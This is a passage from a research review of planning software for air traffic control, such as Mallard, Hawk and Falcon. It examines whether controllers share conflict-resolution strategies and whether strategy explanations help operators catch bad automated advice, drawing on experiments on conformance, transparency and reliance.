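This suggests showing the map and the planner's next actions by default, with the trace available when something goes wrong. But Mallard's three-aircraft plan would not have counted as a failure, because the search found a safe answer. The controller would have had no reason to open the trace unless the map had shown that B could simply descend.

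## Whether air traffic controllers share the same strategies

A map of safe options suits controllers with different habits because each can pick a different action from it, whereas a ranked library applies one order of preference to everyone. Controllers can follow the planner's decisions only if they recognise its strategies, and they will find those decisions reasonable most of the time only if they also rank the strategies roughly as the library does.

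Strategic conformance is the match between how a machine solves a problem and how its user does. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, distinguishes conformance of product, where the planner reaches the controller's solution, from conformance of process, where it weighs the same considerations as the controller. Mallard's designers want both, since they say controllers can verify its rationale as well as its plans. But Westin points out that people's underlying strategies are difficult to determine objectively, so researchers mostly have to infer them from behaviour. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether controllers choose the same solutions than of whether they have the same reasons.

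### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

According to Westin, EUROCONTROL's CORA project at first intended to offer controllers an ordered list of solutions based on a group's answers. But the list might not include what a particular controller would have done. A later European project, MUFASA, avoided this problem by recording controllers' own solutions and playing them back as advice from a machine, without using an algorithm.

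Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part: twelve working en-route controllers, three trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one tower controller. They first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points to create several versions of each scenario, so that participants would not recognise repeated conflicts.

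In the fourth week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios with a program that suggested a solution to each conflict. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. Half of the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions. The other half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict differently, for example by moving the other aircraft. The researchers told the controllers that every suggestion would work but might not be the best available. Afterwards, the controllers reported that they had not recognised their own solutions.

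| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings, so conformance helped. Surprisingly, they still rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 25%. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* gives a count of 61, or 23.8%. Westin's figure of 64 fits the reported total of 337 acceptances out of 512 suggestions, since controllers accepted 192 replays and 145 of their colleagues' solutions.

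If controllers reject a quarter of their own solutions, even a library that perfectly matched one controller's past decisions would suggest some solutions that the same controller would reject. But controllers also accepted more than half of the solutions that differed from their own, so a controller who prefers one solution can often accept another.

Traffic affected acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quieter ones. Westin suggests they may not have evaluated the advice fully when they were short of time. An accepted suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the controller shared the strategy behind it.

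### Looking for the cause

TU Delft's researchers considered three explanations for why controllers rejected the replays. Controllers might be inconsistent over time, they might be biased against advice from machines or from anyone, or the display might not have made the advice clear enough. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, tested these explanations in 2015 with five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees.

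To test for bias, the researchers told the experienced controllers that some suggestions came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between the two labels. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. The differences were small and so was the group, but they suggest caution about Mallard's walkthroughs. If controllers know that experts helped write a planner's strategies, its logic may seem familiar partly for that reason.

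The trainees tested two versions of the solution space diagram, one that showed the safe headings at an aircraft's current speed and one that showed them at every speed it could fly. They found the fuller version more cluttered but better for understanding the reasoning behind a solution. Which version they used made no difference to how many suggestions they accepted. They accepted 14 of the 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of the 18 based on a colleague's. This difference is in the same direction as the MUFASA result but is too small to confirm it.

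Neither test explained the rejections. The remaining possibility was that controllers do not solve the same conflict in the same way each time.

### Agreement in general and disagreement in detail

Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, examined how the same 14 people had solved one conflict by hand. Two aircraft at the same level and speed were on paths that crossed at right angles, and both were equally far from the crossing point, so neither was the obvious one to move. Each person faced this conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios.

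Whether someone was consistent depended on how the researchers described the solution. They found four patterns, and counted a person as consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched:

| What had to match | People who were consistent |
|---|---|
| The aircraft moved first, the type of instruction and the direction | 3 of 14 |
| Whether they gave one instruction or two | 8 of 14 |
| Which aircraft ended up passing behind the other | 8 of 14, of whom seven put the same aircraft behind |
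| Whether they turned the first aircraft behind the other or in front of it | 11 of 14, of whom seven chose behind and four chose in front |

Everyone was consistent by at least one of these descriptions, but the standard is easy to meet. Someone who tossed a coin between "behind" and "in front" would make the same choice at least three times out of four 62.5% of the time (10 of the 16 possible sequences). Among 14 such people, about nine would count as consistent, and the study found 11. The better evidence is that six controllers made the same choice all four times, whereas chance would produce about two. Four of the six always turned the aircraft behind and two always turned it in front, so some controllers have stable habits, but those habits differ.

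Westin and colleagues found no overall consensus on how to solve the conflict. Half of the participants regularly had the same aircraft pass behind the other, but they differed in which aircraft they turned. Some preferred to turn both aircraft slightly, which they considered fairer. The researchers suggest that controllers can agree on a general approach but disagree on the instructions that carry it out, which could explain why earlier studies found them to be alike.

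Mallard's published strategies are too general to show whether controllers would agree on a particular clearance. For example, "One aircraft descends below the level of the conflict" does not specify which aircraft. Controllers could all approve that entry in a review and then disagree about the first clearance it produced. The entry also does not specify when to act. In the experiment, trainees first intervened between 23 and 80 seconds into the scenario, and experienced controllers between 32 and 71. Without intervention, the aircraft would have lost separation at 104 seconds.

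The participants also did not always describe their own habits accurately. After the simulation, the researchers showed them a picture of the conflict and asked how they would prefer to solve it. Nobody proposed turning the aircraft labelled OM3185 behind the other one, although this had been one of the most common solutions in the simulation, at 34% of the total. When controllers explain their choices, they often say only that a solution is "obvious" or "makes sense", much as MYCIN's doctors struggled to justify rules they followed. Mallard's designers revised its rankings after asking controllers for comments, so the lists may reflect what controllers say they prefer more closely than what they do.

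Westin later analysed the manual solutions from all these experiments together. Controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to move one aircraft or both, but not in the direction or exact size of a turn. They also disagreed with each other about how to solve the conflicts.

These results cannot show whether controllers would accept Mallard's order of preference. The simulations kept every aircraft at one level, so controllers never had to choose between a descent, a climb and a sideways move. Controllers who disagree about which way to turn an aircraft might still agree that a descent should come before a climb.

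### Personal, group and optimised advice

The European project MAHALO, which reported in 2022, compared advice based on one controller's habits with advice based on a whole group's. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They analysed data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, excluding two because of faulty data.

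Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- **Personal advice** followed the controller's own pattern of solutions. There was too little data to train a reliable model for each person, so the researchers built these models from the patterns they found in that person's repeated solutions.
- **Group advice** came from a neural network trained on the controllers' combined solutions.
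- **Optimised advice** took no account of controllers' preferences. It came from a program that tried to keep the aircraft separated with as little deviation from their paths as possible.

The group model is the closest thing in these experiments to a shared library, because it applies one set of preferences, taken from many experts, to everyone. Unlike Mallard, it has no named strategies or readable ranking, and it is based on controllers' behaviour instead of their stated judgement.

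Four to six weeks later, the controllers received advice on two of the conflicts. The aircraft's paths met at 68 degrees in one and 134 degrees in the other. Each controller saw each conflict nine times, once for every combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the display showed only a line for the suggested heading. The middle level added a solution space diagram, and the highest added a written explanation that included the target distance between the aircraft. Controllers could accept the suggested turn, alter it, or change the aircraft's altitude instead. Those in Sweden could also reject the suggestion and move the other aircraft.

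The kind of advice that controllers agreed with most depended on the country and the conflict:

| Simulation | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Higher for optimised advice than for personal or group advice |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference between the kinds of advice; more transparency raised agreement with group advice and lowered it for the other two |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Higher for personal and optimised advice than for group advice |
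| Sweden, 134 degrees | Higher for personal and group advice than for optimised advice |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers even rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of working than the personal advice. This may be partly because the personal models were poor. Each relied on six solutions to a conflict, and most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, turn direction or distance. The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it proposed small, early turns that left 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles between the aircraft, while in Sweden it came later and left more than 10 miles. The reversal therefore does not show that Italian controllers care less about conformance than Swedish ones.

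Group advice came last in the first Swedish conflict but did well in the second, where it beat optimised advice. These results suggest that a designer cannot count on controllers to agree with a solution just because it is typical of their colleagues. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude that shaping advice to a group's preferences has no added benefit, which goes a little too far given the result of the second conflict.

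The controllers also rated, from 1 to 6, whether they could understand why the system had suggested a solution. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, with the least transparent display, the middle half of the ratings ran from 5 to 6 for personal advice and from 3 to 6 for group advice. This is only a hint, because differences between individual conditions were not statistically significant, but it bears directly on Mallard. Every suggestion was a change of heading, which any controller would recognise. If some of them still struggled to understand why the system had suggested a particular turn, recognising the type of action was not enough.

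### A distance that the strategy's name leaves out

Much of the disagreement seems to have been about how far apart to keep aircraft. Controllers differ in how much they like to add to the five-mile minimum. Westin and colleagues divided the controllers by how close their usual distance was to the one in the optimised advice. Where the two groups differed significantly, the group with the closer distance nearly always responded more favourably. The exception was the 68-degree conflict in Italy, where the other group agreed more with the advice at the lowest level of transparency.

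When the 134-degree conflict in Italy came with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer group left the proposed distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 miles. That is a substantial change to a plan that already kept the aircraft apart.

The preference for certain distances may also explain why transparency had no significant main effect. The researchers expected more transparent advice to be more popular, but the data showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. They suggest that once the display stated the intended distance, controllers could more easily compare it with their own preference and object. This is not a failure for an operator who has to check a planner's reasons, because the added information may have lowered agreement by giving controllers something specific to disagree with. However, they were disagreeing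 about preferences, and the experiment did not measure whether the same information would help them catch a dangerous suggestion.

Mallard's strategy names do not state a distance, but its lanes sometimes fix one. Two aircraft in opposite lanes are seven miles apart whoever is supervising. A controller who would normally leave ten miles may dislike this but can learn to expect it. "Match speed and trail" is less definite, because one aircraft could follow another at six miles or at twelve. Adding the intended distance and the time of the first instruction to the display would take only a few characters, and would tell controllers about two of the things on which they differed in the experiments.

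### Teaching, adjusting or learning the ranking

Supporters of ranked libraries can reply that controllers need not start with the same strategies if they can learn them in training. Westin argues that teams need harmonised working styles. A sector often has one controller issuing instructions and another planning ahead, and whoever takes over at the end of a shift has to understand the plans already in progress, which is easier when controllers use standard methods.

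It is less clear that training makes people prefer the same solutions. The trainees in the 2015 experiment had taken similar basic courses, and they turned aircraft to the right about 70% of the time, whichever aircraft they moved. The experienced controllers had no such preference. Perhaps trainees start with a shared habit and lose it with experience, but the experiment compared nine people with five, too few people to establish that. A course built around Mallard could teach controllers to predict its rankings, but their ability to do so would not show that the rankings were good. Controllers who had learned them as the correct order might also be less likely to question them.

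Designers could also adjust the library to the person using it. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend separation distance as a setting to personalise. Personal rankings would be much harder to produce. MAHALO's six solutions per conflict were too few for stable personal models. Even at that rate, Mallard's 36 conflict classes would require each controller to solve 216 conflicts. Personal rankings would also complicate handovers, because the next controller would inherit plans based on someone else's preferences.

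A separate ranking for each control centre or sector might be a better compromise. Westin and colleagues note in their 2015 follow-up that working practices differ considerably between countries and centres. Controllers who regularly hand traffic over to one another would have the same lists, which could still reflect local conditions. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

Another option is to learn strategies from what controllers do. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* argues that predefined strategies do not always match an individual operator's decisions, and proposes basing automation on those decisions instead. Van Rooijen and colleagues trained neural networks on the solutions of 12 people with no experience as controllers. According to the MAHALO paper's summary, models trained on one person's data performed significantly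 better than models trained on everyone's, and they predicted best for the people who were most consistent.

*A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Guleria, Tran and colleagues, 2021) combines several learned models to predict how controllers would resolve a conflict, and generates a complete manoeuvre for the aircraft to be moved. This approach depends on controllers resolving conflicts consistently enough for a program to learn how they do it. Even then, a planner that chose its actions this way would lose the advantage claimed for Mallard, because operators could not read its decision steps and would need a post hoc explanation.

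Designers could keep the list readable by using data on controllers' choices only to set its order. They would record which strategy controllers used in each class of conflict and put the most common one first. This would avoid relying on what controllers say they prefer, but it would copy any bad habits they have. A controller who asked why descents came before climbs would learn only that colleagues usually chose descents.

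### Recognising a strategy and preferring it

Operators can check a reason without sharing the preference behind it, so differences in preference weaken the case for ranked libraries less than they may seem to. A controller who would have turned an aircraft can still see that Mallard is descending it to avoid a particular conflict, confirm that the conflict is real, and check that the lower level is free. To understand why Mallard chose a descent over a turn, the controller needs to know how it ranks them and what happened to the higher-ranked options, but doesn't need to agree with the ranking.

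Controllers' preferences become a problem when they judge whether the reason for a plan is good enough, because they can easily mistake a plan they wouldn't have chosen for a bad one. The controllers in MUFASA rejected a quarter of their own workable solutions, so a rejection doesn't reliably show that a plan is flawed. If controllers overruled Mallard that often, they would spend time replacing adequate plans, and each replacement could affect other aircraft.

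Matching a controller's strategies too closely carries a different risk. Westin warns that people can accept and trust a system that conforms to their way of working, regardless of how well it performs. A controller may scrutinise an unfamiliar manoeuvre but approve a familiar one with little checking, even when the planner has used it in the wrong place.

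## Whether strategy explanations help operators catch bad decisions

Familiar strategies could make controllers more comfortable with a planner without making them better at spotting its mistakes. To test this, researchers have to give people some bad advice and count how often they refuse it, but many studies of explanations don't measure this.

### What the studies measure

Studies of explanations report four different outcomes, often under a single heading such as "trust":

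1. People like the explanation, and rate it as clear or useful.
2. They understand the system, or believe that they do.
3. They accept its advice.
4. They reject its advice when it is wrong.

Only the fourth outcome shows that checking works, because a persuasive explanation of a bad decision could produce the other three. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that plans moves in the board game *Risk*. It pairs each intention, such as reinforcing a border, with a specific instruction, such as placing five troops on a certain territory. Mallard links its actions to strategies in a similar way. People rated the program as significantly more transparent and trustworthy when it used these pairs, but they might have given the same ratings to a plan with a mistake in it.

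Correct rejections also have to be read alongside acceptances, since an operator who refused everything would catch every mistake. Suppose a planner makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad, and two controllers judge them:

| | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |
| Controller 2 | 68 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 84 |

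Controllers 1 and 2 have the same overall score, but Controller 1 let through 12 bad suggestions and Controller 2 let through 4. A controller who accepted every suggestion would score 80.

Researchers can separate the ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity) from a general tendency to agree (bias). If *H* is the share of good suggestions that a person accepts, *F* is the share of bad ones, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

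*sensitivity* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*bias* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Controller 1 has a sensitivity of 1.39 and a bias of −0.95, where a negative bias means a tendency to accept. Controller 2 has a sensitivity of 1.88 and a bias of only −0.10. An explanation that helps operators check decisions should raise their sensitivity. If it only makes their bias more negative, they will accept more decisions without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

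### Controllers watching Hawk and Falcon

The closest evidence to Mallard's case comes from Procter and colleagues, who had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon. Hawk's designers took its rules from expert interviews, training materials and discussions with instructors about its performance. According to Carvell and colleagues, one set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten their paths and reduce the time they spend below their cruising levels. Falcon, the optimiser, first looks for the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector. It then finds the aircraft that affect this path, and the aircraft that affect those, and optimises the group together.

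The controllers thought aloud while each program ran a simulated sector. For a selected aircraft, the display circled the "relevant" traffic, meaning the other aircraft that limited what the program could safely do with the selected one. A list showed recent clearances, and for Falcon the display also drew the planned paths.

Controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret. One appreciated that Falcon showed its plans for all the other flights, but added that "it is a lot to interpret". The circles also helped controllers see that Hawk was too cautious about the 12-knot catch-up. To spot this, they needed to know which aircraft Hawk was treating as a risk and how fast that aircraft was going, but not the name of a strategy.

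The controllers also could not tell why Hawk was "over controlling" another aircraft, AKK8, by keeping it on headings when they would have let it resume its own navigation. Circling the relevant traffic does little to explain why a program has not acted. Mallard might do better here, because it plans rejoining the route as an action with its own trigger. A controller could look up what the aircraft was waiting for, but only if Mallard had planned for it to rejoin.

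These sessions show that controllers can find a fault in a planner's reasoning, but not how often they do. Procter and colleagues were trying to improve the displays, and they report no count of mistakes controllers caught or missed. They also had no comparison group without the circles.

They also did not test a ranked library, since Hawk does not search a list of strategies. Hawk may have been easier to interpret simply because it does less. Mallard would use familiar tactics, as Hawk does, but plan for the whole sector, as Falcon does, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether controllers would find it easier to interpret, like Hawk, or harder, like Falcon.

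### When controllers want a reason

Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want an explanation at all. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. They then considered 11 goals that they might have, including these:

| Goal or situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
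|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Explaining the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the system | 6 of 8 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts received different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1 of 8, and only on request |

All eight controllers would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven saw no need for a reason in that case. This is sensible if the controller and the planner have judged the traffic separately. If each chose badly in one case out of 20 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would choose badly in only one case out of 400, and even then they would often make different mistakes.

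A planner that uses a library of experts' strategies is more likely to make the same mistakes as expert operators. If experts tend to overlook something when they plan an aircraft's descent, a planner that copies their tactics and rankings may overlook it too, so their agreement with the planner is weaker evidence that the plan is good. A controller who sees the planner's proposal first may not have made an independent judgement.

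The main danger of familiarity is that a controller may approve a bad decision because it looks normal. Suppose Mallard proposes to descend an aircraft to flight level 340 to avoid a conflict. The controller has just agreed by telephone to accept another aircraft at that level from the next sector, but nobody has entered the change into the system. Most controllers would have chosen the same descent, so this one may approve it before remembering the call. An odd-looking turn would have prompted them to ask for the reason and look at the traffic again.

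Fennedy and colleagues similarly warn that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, could lead controllers under stress to follow advice without enough scrutiny. This risk is plausible, but their study did not test it, because they interviewed controllers about an imaginary system.

Supporters of ranked libraries can fairly reply that familiarity also makes faults easier to recognise. The controllers dismissed Hawk's 12-knot problem at once because they had seen many aircraft catch up with others. In the MUFASA experiment, controllers rejected a quarter of their own past solutions, so they evidently don't approve everything that resembles their own work. But those solutions were all workable, so rejecting them doesn't show that controllers would catch a bad one. Familiarity probably both helps controllers spot mistakes when they check a decision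 and gives them less reason to check.

### A comparison that left out wrong advice

In a European project called ARTIMATION, controllers preferred to have no explanation. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested three displays with 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions, resolved each conflict. The displays presented its answer in different ways:

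- The "black box" showed only the recommended paths and the instructions to give.
- The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller delayed.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposed solution for up to a minute, then drew the solution they wanted to give. All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Six of the 10 students also preferred it.

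The explanations did not make people feel they understood the solutions better. Participants rated the statement "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" from 1 to 5. In easy scenarios, the averages were 4.33 for the black box, 4.33 for the heat map and 4.22 for the storyboard. In hard scenarios, all three averaged 3.44.

The result is also a reason for caution about showing operators a map of safe options, since the heat map is one. Some participants liked working out their own solution from it and allowing for weather that the algorithm did not account for. Others said that it hid important information on the radar screen and took too long to read when several aircraft were involved.

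Hurter and colleagues conclude that designers should not add explanations to tasks under severe time pressure. This is reasonable advice about workload, but they report no deliberately bad solutions, so we do not know which display would have helped controllers catch one. Some participants worried that controllers who came to trust such a tool would carry out its suggestions without checking them. Neither this experiment nor MAHALO's tests of agreement with advice were set up to measure this.

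### Early experiments with wrong advice

Experiments outside air traffic control have included wrong advice, and some early results were discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, using models that gave the same predictions but differed in the number of inputs and in whether people could see their workings.

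People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow it when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its sizeable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. Testing whether controllers can predict Mallard's next move would therefore not show whether they can tell when that move is wrong.

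van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested explanations closer to those of a ranked library. A program advised people on managing diabetes and justified its advice with either a rule or an example. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than advice without an explanation.

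Military research on unmanned vehicles was more encouraging. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants command a mixed group of vehicles with help from a program, and varied how much information the program displayed. Researchers commonly distinguish three levels of transparency: the program's plan, the reasons for its recommendation, and the predicted outcome.

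Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, summarises a series of US Army experiments in which people were better at accepting a program's correct plans and rejecting its incorrect ones when the program was more transparent. A 2022 review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes an experiment in which transparency improved both kinds of judgement, and a similar experiment that replicated the result.

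These results are the strongest evidence for readable planners because they include correct rejections. However, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) notes that although transparency usually helps people use advice accurately, some studies found no benefit and others found that it made people too ready to agree.

### Recent experiments with unmanned vehicles

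Two papers from 2025 examined the disagreement more closely, using much the same task. On each mission, participants chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and allow for route conditions such as rain or traffic. A program recommended one vehicle but sometimes missed one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

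In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) made the program's recommendation wrong on 20% of missions. The basic display showed how much weight the program gave to each factor. The full display also showed how it had calculated each vehicle's scores. If the program had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol would appear on the map but not in the calculation, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the two. On some missions, participants could choose which display to use.

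In the first experiment, with 73 students, the results were:

| | Basic display | Full display | Participant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Bias (more negative means readier to agree) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

Neither sensitivity nor the rate at which participants rejected wrong advice differed significantly between the displays. If anything, participants rejected wrong advice most often with the basic display. The full explanation therefore made them more willing to agree without making them better at judging when to agree.

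Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that their design was partly to blame. Participants had previewed each mission before seeing the advice, and the basic and full displays had appeared in random order, which may have stopped people from developing a method for using the extra information. A second experiment, with 88 students, removed both features. The full display made decisions faster but still did not make them more accurate. Greater transparency did improve accuracy when the researchers combined these results with their earlier studies of the task. The combined analysis is the better guide to the average effect, but the lack of improvement in both experiments suggests that the benefit is not dependable.

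Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Their 142 participants chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and on 85% without one. Those who saw the program's calculations also had to report whether these were accurate, and they were right 93% of the time with a recommendation and 94% without one. The second difference is very small but statistically significant. The results suggest that a recommendation can improve people's choices while making them check the details slightly less.

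That gives some support to showing operators information without telling them what to do. But seeing the program's calculations improved participants' choices only when they also received a recommendation. A display without the planner's advice might make controllers examine the information more closely without helping them decide.

### Results from 2026

The newest experiments mostly concern advice from language models and other AI systems, and they show how easily a combined score can hide a failure to catch mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured "appropriate reliance", which counts both following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Adding explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement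 therefore did not come from catching errors, and the paper warns against reading it as evidence that people could tell correct advice from incorrect.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutrally worded explanation than without one. A very persuasive style did not make them follow the predictions more often still, possibly because they found it unconvincing. Wording as plain as a strategy's name could therefore still influence operators unduly.

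*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people found explanations more helpful than no explanation but relied on wrong advice just as much with them as without. Participants also reported using the explanations more when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%), which is the opposite of what a checker should do.

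*Show me the evidence* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, is more hopeful. In earlier studies, fluent summaries had misled people. The explanations in this experiment cited specific evidence and stated how each piece had affected the AI's verdict, which may have made inconsistencies easier to notice. The paper also warns that an explanation could mislead people by presenting evidence selectively or out of context.

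### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because only some explanations give people something to compare with the world. In the unmanned vehicle experiments, people could see a mistake as a mismatch between the map and the calculation. Mallard's trace allows the same kind of comparison for the conflict listed in it, but not for a strategy that Mallard's search rejected.

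The form of the explanation matters as well as the amount. Gegoff and colleagues showed some participants only each vehicle's final scores and showed others the calculations as well. Those who saw the calculations made correct decisions in 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 19.9 seconds for the others. The researchers attribute the faster decisions to the simple symbols in the fuller display. By contrast, experts in the ARTIMATION experiment found the storyboard too slow, and participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study seem to have been overwhelmed. Operators can read a strategy's name quickly, but it doesn't show them a calculation they could check for mistakes.

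Time pressure and other work make operators less likely to make the comparison. Participants in the vehicle experiments had up to 24, 30 or 60 seconds for each decision, depending on the experiment, and no other task. A controller has to watch a whole sector and talk to pilots. Citing earlier research, Tatasciore and colleagues note that people use advice less well under high time pressure or with additional tasks, and that transparency does not seem to offset this.

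The participants also had unusually good conditions for learning to recognize mistakes. The program's recommendation was wrong on about one mission in five, and participants found out after each mission whether they had chosen correctly. A planner fit for live traffic would have to be wrong far less often, so controllers would have less reason to stay alert for errors. They would also get less feedback. If Mallard moves three aircraft when moving one would have been enough, all three stay safely apart, and the controller can't tell from the outcome that there was a better plan.

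However, most participants in the vehicle experiments were students doing an unfamiliar task, whereas controllers are experts. The ARTIMATION experts tended to compare the algorithm's solution with their own, which is a useful check even without an explanation. This check works best when they have had time to find their own solution first.

### Reasons that stay hidden until someone asks

These results are relevant to Kent and colleagues' decision to show Mallard's reasoning on its live display only when the controller asks for it. Many controllers would probably welcome this. Fennedy and colleagues' participants suggested a "Why?" button and a way to switch explanations off, and Hurter and colleagues' participants generally wanted to call up such tools when they needed them.

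Tatasciore and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. In their second experiment, participants saw the basic display by default and could open the full one with a click. The researchers avoided any delay or clutter that might discourage people from opening it, but participants did so on only 43% of missions, and 21 of the 88 never did. In the first experiment, participants chose a display before seeing the advice, and they picked the full one on 39% of missions. Neither experiment found that letting people choose made decisions more accurate than a fixed display did.

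People in the first experiment chose the full display more often for missions they thought were difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Difficulty is an imperfect guide to whether the advice is wrong. If people opened the reasoning on 43% of missions regardless of whether the advice was right, they would not see the reasoning for 57% of bad recommendations. Controllers with a busy sector might look even less often.

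Hiding the reasons does not necessarily make live control less safe, since participants with the full display did not reject significantly more wrong advice in the first experiment. But if controllers seldom read the reasons during live work, designers cannot credit them with preventing mistakes there. The case for Mallard's readable steps is stronger in training and review, where instructors have time to replay its decisions. Training might also help controllers catch mistakes in live traffic by teaching them which situations the planner handles badly, though nobody has yet tested this with Mallard.

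A better live display might always show the part of the reason that controllers can check quickly and leave the rest in the detailed view. For each clearance, it could circle the other aircraft in the conflict and give the time and predicted distance. The circles in Procter and colleagues' sessions were enough to show that Hawk was too cautious, and one of Fennedy and colleagues' participants said simple keywords would be enough.

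*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), on the digital twin that Mallard uses, gives a sample explanation that goes a little further. In it, a program turned aircraft A because A would otherwise have come too close to aircraft B, and the program would have done nothing if B had been 1,000 feet higher. For the descent of aircraft C in the earlier example, Mallard could report: "C descends to avoid A. Not needed if A stays on its centreline." This would direct the controller to the earlier move that caused the problem. However, Mallard would have to choose the right alternative to mention, and might need another simulation to confirm it.

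The display could also open the detailed view automatically when a decision deserves closer checking, for example when one of Mallard's own fixes has created the conflict it is now solving. Controllers would see the reasons for some plans they would not have thought to question. But they might start to treat every unmarked plan as safe, and Mallard can only mark problems that appear in its data. It would not mark the descent to flight level 340, because the telephone call is not in that data.

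## What the restriction costs, and what happens when no strategy fits

A planner restricted to experts' tactics might be easy to check but produce worse plans than an unrestricted one. In an article that Stuff reprinted from The Conversation in August 2026, a controller points out that an AI system can look at a flight's whole path across the network, where even a small change of speed or heading can make a big difference. Controllers who each look after one sector don't normally work like that, so a library of their tactics is unlikely to include such changes. To measure how a library affects the quality of plans, researchers would have to grade planners with and without one on the same traffic, and the closest they have come is an exam for trainee controllers.

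### An exam designed for people

NATS puts all its new trainees through a five-month basic course. They work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, while someone plays the pilots and an instructor guides and grades the trainees. Carvell and colleagues adapted this course for programs in a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, and called the result Machine Basic Training.

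Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but they don't see the exam exercises. In the exam, the program controls three 30-minute simulations while an instructor watches and writes a report on each. The instructor marks four competencies: safety, controlling (technique), planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor then reads the reports and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The program must be satisfactory in all four to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, but a repeated fault counts much more than an isolated slip.

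Grades like these are useful only if instructors agree. To check this, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by programs and some by human trainees. The mean Spearman correlation, which compares how two instructors rank the runs, was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. These are not two separate confirmations, because for *m* instructors and no tied scores:

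*mean Spearman correlation* = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

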